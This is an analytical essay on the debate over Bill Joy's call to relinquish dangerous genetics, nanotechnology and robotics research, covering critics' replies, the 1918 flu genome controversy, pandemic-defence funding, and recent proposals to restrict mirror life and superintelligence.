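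Joy thought nuclear weapons had been easier to police than genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be. Military and commercial nuclear work were reasonably separate, governments could keep the military research in national laboratories, and outsiders could detect tests and measure radioactivity. The newer technologies have no such division between military and commercial work. A company developing a drug may use the same equipment and methods as someone developing a weapon, so an inspector who finds them learns very little about what the work is for. Joy's general rule was that verification gets harder as forbidden work gets harder to distinguish from legitimate work.

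Joy was nevertheless encouraged by work already done under the Biological Weapons Convention. But Whitehair and Brugger explain in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the convention had no verification measures and that countries had been negotiating since 1995 to add some. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

The American negotiator, Mahley (2001), gave reasons directly relevant to Joy's plan in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*. Inspectors can police chemical weapons because the ingredients are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of recognisable plants make them. But almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would see a nearly random sample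 of sites, mostly in the countries least likely to cheat. They might also learn trade secrets, since a plant's capacity alone shows how large a market its owner expects.

The United States had a large biotechnology industry and the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, so it had its own reasons to keep inspectors out. But counting laboratories is a problem whatever its motives were, and Joy's inspectors would have faced a larger version of that problem.

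Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates were still settling in August 2026 what future talks on verification might cover. They had agreed on most of a draft report, but NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that, with five days of negotiation left, they remained deeply divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. So more than 25 years after Joy's essay, countries have not agreed on inspections even for weapons they have already banned.

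Joy also wanted the scientists and engineers who adopted his Hippocratic-style code to report violations, even at high personal cost. He cited Hans Bethe, a Manhattan Project physicist who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet case gives some support to relying on insiders to report violations. Zilinskas writes that what outsiders know about the programme comes from scientists and administrators in its civilian branch who either defected or spoke out in Russia after 1991. They came forward late, but they provided information that inspectors had not.

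Whistleblowers are much less useful against someone who works alone, as Kaczynski did. Joy told Walker that he worried most about an ordinary business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. Whistleblowers could help more there, because an engineer inside the company may notice a problem that no inspector would know to look for.

### Kurzweil's narrower ban

Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real but rejected Joy's remedy. In October 2000, he argued in *Promise and Peril* that nobody could abandon a field like nanotechnology, because it results from a general trend towards making things smaller and many unconnected projects contribute to it. He warned that broad bans would push the work underground, where the only experts left would be terrorists and other irresponsible people.

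These two points are hard to reconcile. If nanotechnology needs many projects and an advanced industry, a few people in hiding would make slow progress. A hidden state programme can make much more, as the Soviet one showed, and in genetics even a small group can use published methods and common equipment. The argument about research going underground is therefore strongest for genetics and for governments.

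Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous designs instead of imposing broad bans. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded, against building machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was a ban on self-replicating machines that carry their own instructions for copying.

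Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had designed an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which a machine has to get its instructions from a secure central server. If the machine escapes, or if the operators turn the server off, it can't copy itself. Living cells carry their own instructions in DNA, so the method can't yet make an engineered virus safe. Kurzweil hoped that nanotechnology would eventually replace DNA with something that could be controlled this way.

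The broadcast architecture protects well against accidents, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately building a machine with the instructions inside, and an attacker might also take over the server. If gray goo is much more likely to come from a weapon than from an accident, as Freitas's analysis suggests, Kurzweil's safeguards deal with the smaller part of the problem. His other measures, including regulation, defensive technology and computer-assisted surveillance, would have to deal with the rest.

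Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, a self-replicating program that did not exist a few decades earlier. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed defences, and he estimated the damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill people, and thought it strengthened his case, because more people are willing to release a virus that isn't deadly and others are fairly relaxed about stopping it. He expected a far more intense response to a lethal replicator.

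Joy drew the opposite lesson. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said the day after the "I Love You" virus spread around the world in May 2000 that someone might soon release a self-propagating bomb just as easily. The virus fits his argument better than Kurzweil's. Software defenders usually begin with a copy of a virus that has already infected somebody. The victims can reinstall their programs, but people have no backups. Low average damage is also a poor guide to the worst single case, which is what worried Joy.

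### More on the costs of stopping

Max More of the Extropy Institute called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered them both cures and military power, and that they had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than these technologies. But that failure was only partial, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and many others that could have built them did not. Partial success is valuable with nuclear weapons, but it is worth much less with a technology that lets one person start a plague.

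More also argued that only responsible people would obey a ban, so it would disarm them and leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technology faster and concentrate on defences. This argument is persuasive where defence depends on the same knowledge as attack, as it does with vaccines. But a country can give up a weapon and keep its defences, as the United States did with biological weapons. Faster development also helps only if defences improve more quickly than weapons.

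More's argument about the lives lost to relinquishment is harder to answer. He compared Joy to Pascal, who recommended belief in God because it requires little sacrifice and may save the believer from hell. Relinquishment looks like a good bet only if the sacrifice is also small, and More thought it would condemn billions of people to diseases that the new technologies could cure. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" of humanity.

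Suppose relinquishment delayed by 20 years treatments that would have saved 20 million lives a year. As a result, 400 million people would die, or about 7 percent of the six billion alive in 2000. For someone who counts only the deaths of living people, relinquishment would be justified only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. A much smaller reduction would be enough for anyone who also counts future generations. Max More thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding, so on his view it would not reduce the risk at all.

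More and Joy also differed in what they valued. More wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he also cared about knowledge and progress. That is a strange position to take on extinction, since extinction would end knowledge and progress too.

### Moravec and the Stanford symposium

Joy faced several of his opponents at Stanford on 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had called the meeting to discuss whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100, a question that recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec had raised. According to a transcript on organism.earth, Moravec said the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero". He argued from Joy's own premises that the work needs no special materials and can be done on a small scale. He also argued that competition would drive development,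 since a company whose process is slightly better grows at the expense of its rivals.

Moravec was also confident that society could defend itself, comparing it to an organism that evolves an immune system after pathogens appear. Anyone can learn to make a bomb, but bombings remain isolated because institutions have learned to counter them. An engineered disease might do considerable damage at first, he said, but then a thousand times as many people would work on stopping it as had worked on creating it. Nanotechnology could counter biotechnology, and people could evade diseases by ceasing to be biological.

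Something that copies itself grows a thousandfold in ten doublings, so the defenders' thousand-to-one advantage is smaller than it sounds. They have to finish before too many people die, and extra researchers can shorten the development of a vaccine only so far. Becoming a robot doesn't answer Joy either, because he thought that humanity might be lost that way. Moravec may have been right that nobody could stop the technology, but this doesn't make it any safer.

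The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, an account by a spectator who sympathised with Joy, describes several clashes between Joy and Merkle. Merkle wanted his own side to develop nanotechnology before someone with a different view of the world did. Joy asked him whether the technology was mainly offensive or defensive, and Merkle avoided a direct answer. The question was a good one because a lead in a technology that favours attackers may not protect the leader. Kurzweil read out a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development in case it harmed the world, but about half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed would probably be naive.

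### Whether anyone can choose in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected that people can't tell which research to give up. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he recalled that engineers built the first shared computers to spread the cost of a $2 million processor. They built the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, to avoid buying more machines. Both succeeded because they let people share information, which the engineers hadn't planned. He wrote that people can't agree even in hindsight whether cars were good for society, so they can hardly judge technologies that don't exist yet.

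Kurzweil and Dertouzos then argued about this in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Kurzweil called Dertouzos's point about people's lack of foresight irrelevant, because nobody needs to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen. This seems right. Dertouzos also recommended stopping when danger is imminent. But recognising that moment takes some of the foresight he said people lack, and a self-replicating weapon may already have been released by the time anyone recognises the danger.

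In his reply, Dertouzos added that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant. Even if that is true, it doesn't address Joy's concern, because a constant share of murderers becomes much more dangerous when each of them can kill a million people.

Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, where the organisers had asked Dyson to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. He agreed that the dangers were real but opposed any censorship of scientific inquiry. He cited the poet John Milton, who in 1644 urged the English Parliament not to require licences for printing. Although religious wars had made books seem deadly, Milton argued that the authorities should punish a book only after it had done harm. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

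The comparison fails for the worst cases, because after an extinction nobody is left to punish anyone. Unlike a book, a virus can also hurt people without first persuading them. Dyson didn't fully follow Milton's rule, since the gene-splicing guidelines he admired banned some experiments in advance. He seems to have objected less to bans than to governments imposing them on scientists who could impose their own.

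Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, stated the common verdict most bluntly. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. He joked that if aliens landed, Joy would scream and run in circles while the Men in Black asked to see their passports. Yudkowsky proposed no remedy of his own in the message.

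### How far Joy and Kurzweil agreed

Kurzweil wrote that in debates he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. He said that he and Joy disagreed, if at all, about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how much to give up. Both wanted ethical rules for scientists and some outside oversight, and both accepted that this would reduce people's privacy somewhat.

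Joy and Kurzweil may have been closer than even Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil and More thought Joy wanted to end whole fields of research, but Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge" and of giving up "certain GNR technologies". Joy thought that golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He was partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because he never listed the research he wanted to stop.

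Joy and Kurzweil did disagree about defence, which Kurzweil trusted much more, and about whether to restrict knowledge or only the things people make with it. Joy wanted to restrict knowledge because designs are so easy to copy that a ban on building something is weak once its design is public. But the same knowledge often has good uses. Research into what makes a virus contagious, for example, could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Kurzweil would presumably have allowed the research and banned the weapon. Joy might have stopped the research too, but he gave no rule for deciding such cases.

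## What Joy did next and what became of his proposal

Joy left Sun in September 2003. In an interview with *Wired* soon afterwards, *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said he stood by everything in the essay but was holding back the book he had planned as a sequel. He had written two manuscripts. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed any longer. The second set out what to do, but he was not satisfied with his prescriptions and felt that nobody gets a second chance at such a book.

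In a talk three years later, he gave another reason for giving up on the book. He said he had been working on it in a New York hotel, with one room full of books about plagues and nuclear bombs, when the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened, and thousands of people then began writing about the same danger. The two reasons are compatible, but the one he gave Reiss is more damaging to his proposal, because it shows that more than three years after calling relinquishment the only realistic alternative, he still couldn't explain to his own satisfaction how to carry it out.

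The proposal Joy described to Reiss was also milder than the one in his essay. He didn't want the government to control dangerous research, because he thought centralised strategies don't work. He wanted scientists to police themselves, with an oath and with international bodies like Pugwash, which brings scientists together to discuss nuclear policy. His proposal no longer included the inspectors he had called for in 2000. Joy answered "Catastrophe" when asked what would make scientists accept such rules, although the rules were meant to prevent one.

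Joy had also lowered his forecast for computing power. In 2000 he expected computers to become a million times as powerful by 2030. He now said that ordinary silicon had at least another decade of progress left, which would make computers 100 times as powerful, or perhaps 1,000 times with faster algorithms, and that Moore's law might end around 2014. He did not mention molecular electronics, which had changed his mind in 1999. A factor of 1,000 gives much less support to his date for intelligent robots, but neither Reiss nor Joy brought up that date.

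### The 1918 flu genome

Joy had complained to Reiss about scientists who wanted to put the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet. In October 2005 American researchers announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the government published its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Joy and Kurzweil responded in The New York Times on 17 October with an opinion piece, *Recipe for Destruction* (2005). They called the publication "extremely foolish" and the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction".

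They argued that publishing the genome was more dangerous than publishing precise designs for an atomic bomb. Someone with the genome could make and release the virus more easily than someone with the designs could build and detonate a bomb, because the virus needs no plutonium or enriched uranium. A deadly and highly contagious virus could also kill tens of millions of people, or hundreds of millions by some estimates, whereas an atomic bomb in an American city might kill as many as a million.

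The first comparison applies Joy's old argument about knowledge-enabled mass destruction to a real case. It takes little account of the skill an attacker needs, though Joy and Kurzweil did admit that synthesising the virus from scratch would be difficult. The second assumes that the virus would be about as deadly now as in 1918. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* (2012) disputes this, arguing that most people have since been exposed to related strains, that the world uses nearly 450 million doses of flu vaccine a year, and that antibiotics can treat the secondary infections that killed many of the 1918 victims. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, but they don't make the release of the virus an acceptable risk.

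Joy and Kurzweil thought scientists could publish particular findings, for example that one mutation may partly explain why the virus was so virulent, but should share the exact genome only with researchers who gave suitable security assurances. They wanted scientific organisations to agree internationally on limits to such publications. They also called for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and man-made viruses, and mentioned RNA interference, which silences chosen genes, as a promising method. They conceded that it was rather late to withdraw this genome from publication.

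The plan included something each man had wanted in 2000, when Joy argued for restricting knowledge and Kurzweil for giving up only specific dangers while building defences. But it called for very little relinquishment. Joy and Kurzweil objected to publishing the virus's genetic sequence but did not object to rebuilding the virus, although a laboratory that holds a live virus can have an accident even if the sequence stays secret.

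Twelve days earlier, in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) had argued for publication. Fauci ran the government's infectious disease institute and Gerberding ran its Centers for Disease Control. They were worried about H5N1, a bird flu that had infected at least 116 people in Asia since late 2003 and killed 60. The 1918 work had identified ten genetic changes associated with spread between humans, and the bird flu already had five of them. Scientists could now watch for the others and look for new targets for drugs and vaccines. Fauci and Gerberding added that the techniques were already available to anyone with the will and means, and that a worldwide ban on such research would be "impossible and counterproductive".

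Their best example doesn't quite settle the matter, because under Joy and Kurzweil's plan scientists could have published the ten changes and withheld the rest. The stronger argument for publishing the full genome is that nobody knows in advance which researcher will find something useful in it, and a permission system would shut some of those people out. Fauci and Gerberding were less convincing when they weighed "certain benefits" against "theoretical risks", because the benefits were not certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 50 million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths.

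They also relied on a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which had unanimously endorsed publication. That review was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted on it only at the last minute, and Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he could and would have published regardless of the board's decision.

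The board came closer to Joy's position in December 2011, after two laboratories had altered H5N1 so it could travel through the air between ferrets. This time it urged the scientists to leave critical details out of their papers. By March 2012 it had reversed itself, and both groups later published. The writer in American Scientist approved, and pointed out that colleagues had been discussing the experiments at conferences and in emails long before anyone submitted a paper. This is a serious problem for restricted access, because a rule that applies at publication comes too late. A workable rule would have to apply when someone proposes the experiment, which is much closer to the relinquishment Joy asked for in 2000.

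### Paying for defences

By the time of the flu article, Joy was a partner at Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm that had backed Sun. By his account, the article worried John Doerr and other partners, who looked into the world's pandemic preparations and found many gaps. In February 2006 the firm announced a $200 million fund for detecting, preventing and treating pandemic diseases. VentureBeat's *Kleiner Perkins surprises with $200 million pandemic fund* (2006) describes the fund as the first of its kind in the country and says one would expect it from a firm with Joy as a partner.

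Joy explained the fund that month at the TED conference, in a talk called *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (2006). He hoped to speed up about ten projects, including new antiviral drugs, rapid tests and vaccines that manufacturers could produce quickly. He said that a pandemic kills about a thousand times as many people as a normal flu season, which looks too high. The firm said in its own press release that ordinary flu kills half a million people a year, so the 1918 pandemic killed about 100 times as many, or perhaps 350 times as many after adjusting for world population growth.

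The fund's record is respectable. Axios' *The legacy of Kleiner Perkins' 2006 pandemic fund* (2020) lists several of the fund's companies that were working on covid-19, including Novavax, which later brought a vaccine to market. BioCryst, the fund's first investment, had already won emergency approval for a swine flu drug in 2009. The fund's most valuable result may have come from lobbying. Beth Seidenberg, a partner who helped manage it, went to Washington once or twice a month to argue for a federal agency to pay for developing drugs and vaccines against such emergencies. The agency, BARDA, began in 2006 and by 2020 had awarded Moderna $483 million for its covid vaccine. This is Seidenberg's account of her own work, and other people wanted such an agency too, so it is hard to know how much difference she made.

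Kleiner Perkins never raised a second pandemic fund. Seidenberg told Primack (2014), in *Silicon Valley's earlier effort to stop pandemics like Ebola*, that returns would be "fine" and that the firm had simply stopped raising small specialised funds. But she also said that building a company around a single pandemic was too risky, because its income would depend on the pandemic happening and on governments buying the product. The fund therefore backed only companies whose products would also sell in ordinary times. Joy had told Reiss in 2003 that markets neglect catastrophes, and his own firm's experience supports that view, since a defence useful only in a disaster needs a buyer like BARDA.

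All this fits poorly with the essay, which extended Joy's case against shields to genetics. It conflicts less with his objection to a nanotechnological immune system, because a stock of antiviral drugs cannot spread uncontrollably through the biosphere. Joy seems to have dropped the claim about genetics without saying so.

Joy continued to think that defence would not be enough. In the talk he said that better technology for health, education and the environment would not solve the problem he had described in *Wired*, because "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology". He still thought that attackers had the advantage, so society would have to limit individuals' access to "pandemic power", which meant limiting access to some information. He knew that scientists would hate this. He also wanted sensible defences, because no limit would stop every crazy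 person.

This is a better position than the one he took in 2000, because he no longer expected a defence to be perfect. He justified the fund by saying that it might not stop a pandemic but made one less likely to get past us. The two halves of his plan still conflict somewhat, because research on defences produces knowledge that attackers can use. Joy saw this, and told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that if the tools for curing many diseases became available to everyone, including people of bad intent, he didn't know how we would defend ourselves.

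Joy also proposed a new policy to Huang, to "price catastrophe into the cost of doing business". Companies would have to insure themselves against the harm their products might do. Actuaries would estimate the risk, dangerous products would become expensive, and the worst would leave the market. Joy would even let a company sell a new drug without a regulator's approval if it could convince an insurer that the drug was safe.

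Insurance suits moderate accidents that happen often enough for actuaries to count them, but it works badly for the disasters Joy had in mind. Actuaries have no statistics on engineered pandemics, and an insurer that owed compensation for ten million deaths would go bankrupt, so the premium could never reflect the full loss. Terrorists don't buy insurance, but the proposal does fit Joy's worry about a business venture that goes wrong in a way nobody foresaw, though actuaries are also likely to miss such harms.

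By this time Joy didn't believe humanity would become extinct this century, he told Huang, "though we could make a pretty big mess". In the essay he had cited Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30 percent. He didn't explain why his view had changed, and Huang didn't press him.

### How the robots dropped out

Joy spent most of his remaining years at Kleiner Perkins, where he stayed until 2014, on green technology, according to DW's *Is the savior battery nigh?*. In *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011), he said that the issues in his essay "still bear down on us" but that climate change had become almost more pressing to him. He said he preferred to work on solutions because he wasn't very good at policy and found it depressing. He was speaking three weeks after the nuclear accident at Fukushima, which he took as a sign of how hard it is to regain control of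 a technology once it is lost. He thought a replicating virus would be far worse.

In the same interview Joy summed up the *Wired* essay as being about a small number of individuals committing terrorism. That summary covers only half of the essay and leaves out his fear that robots would outcompete people, which began in the hotel bar with Kurzweil. He didn't raise that fear in his later interview with Gardels either. That interview was about a company developing cheap solid batteries, and in it he argued for government help to retire coal and gas plants early.

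Joy does not appear to have said anything prominent about AI since the essay, which is a pity, because intelligent machines are the part of his forecast that has come closest to happening. His silence could mean that he changed his mind or that he found other work more useful. He told Bochannek that computer science had never accepted the need to build safe software and had no equivalent of California's earthquake building codes. He was talking about bugs and viruses, but many people now make the same complaint about AI.

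### Who took up the essay

The essay was widely debated in Germany. Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, printed a translation in June 2000 and introduced it on the front page. He was trying to bring science into the paper's arts pages, which had until then dealt mainly with high culture. In its introduction to Schirrmacher's *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech*, the website Edge credited him with bringing Joy, Kurzweil, the geneticist Craig Venter and others to the forefront of German debate within a few weeks. Edge was collaborating with the newspaper and had reason to praise him, but a critic noticed the change too. Hermes, writing in the left-wing weekly Jungle World, complained that the paper was pelting its readers daily with a new technophile creed, and that Schirrmacher sounded like Cassandra but was really fascinated.

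If Hermes was right, the German debate did little for relinquishment. Schirrmacher also gave space to the other side. *Beyond 2001* (Schirrmacher, 2000) describes a visitor to Dallas who tells himself that Joy's worries are only the science fiction of a runaway engineer, and is pleased to find a rejoinder by Freitas. The debate made Joy's fears familiar to German readers, but there is no sign that it led anyone to give up research.

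The legal scholar John McGinnis took the proposal itself more seriously and rejected it. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that a ban on general AI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could not work because nobody could verify it. The same research has civilian and military uses, and a country could easily hide it. He also argued that because AI is central to modern military power, giving it up would "empower the worst nations on earth". He doubted that Joy's oath would work either, because governments might pressure scientists, profits might tempt them, and many would be unsure which research was harmful or would disagree with Joy. He wanted the government to support "friendly" AI so that it would arrive before more dangerous kinds.

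McGinnis's point about bad governments depends on his point about verification, because a ban that inspectors could check would bind those governments too. Verification now looks somewhat easier than it did in 2010. The most capable AI systems come from huge data centres that need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and these are much harder to hide than a few programmers. This also counts against Joy's view that such technologies would need no large facilities. But a finished system is easy to copy, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce limits on the most capable systems for a while, but not stop others from building equally capable ones later.

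Histories of AI risk often mention Joy. Edge's *The Myth Of AI* calls the essay "highly influential" and mentions it alongside a book by the astronomer Martin Rees. An interviewer in IEET's *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI* lists Joy with Nick Bostrom and the Singularity Institute among those who had raised existential risk. A 2017 anthology on the governance of emerging technologies reprinted the essay. These references show that people who work on such risks know the essay and regard it as an early warning, but they don't show that those people adopted his remedy.

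In *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, Pethokoukis, a critic of the essay, makes the boldest claim for its influence, suggesting that it may have helped to stop molecular manufacturing. The American government began its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 amid talk of Drexler's machines but never pursued them, possibly because of the fears Joy had spread. If so, Joy got some of the relinquishment he wanted, and Pethokoukis thinks the loss was terrible. He cites the economist Eli Dourado, who estimated that even a one percent chance of doubling the world's output would make bringing nanotechnology forward by a year worth about a trillion dollars. The arithmetic is right, since one percent of a year's world output is about a trillion dollars, but it leaves out any chance of disaster. Joy's influence on the government's decision is also doubtful, because Smalley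 and other chemists were telling the government that assemblers could not work, and a funding agency that believed them would have had reason enough to reject assemblers without Joy's warnings.

### Mirror life and superintelligence

Two recent campaigns look much like what Joy proposed, though the resemblance does not show that he influenced either.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Living things build their proteins from left-handed molecules and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria recognise molecules largely by shape, so many of them might fail to recognise or attack a mirror bacterium. It could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists thought such a bacterium was at least ten years away. Some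 of them had hoped to build mirror cells themselves. One of these, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up the work.

They proposed that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and that funders should not pay for research with that goal, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. This is the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil favoured, but it begins earlier than in most of his examples, before anyone is able to make the dangerous thing. So far it depends mostly on voluntary restraint, and no treaty has been written for the purpose. Nobody has made a mirror cell, and scientists are still debating how early research should stop, including whether anyone should build a mirror version of the ribosome.

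The other campaign began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. It would not cover other kinds of AI. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. No government has imposed the ban, and the leading companies are still building more capable systems.

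The mirror-life scientists have an easier task than the signatories who want to ban superintelligence. Few people stand to make money from a mirror bacterium, while the companies closest to superintelligence would have to give up potentially enormous profits. A chemist can also tell a single mirror molecule from a living mirror cell, but superintelligence has no such boundary, because the methods that improve a useful system might also produce it. The signatories would have to say which systems a ban covers before anyone has built the one they fear. Joy never answered that question about his own proposal.
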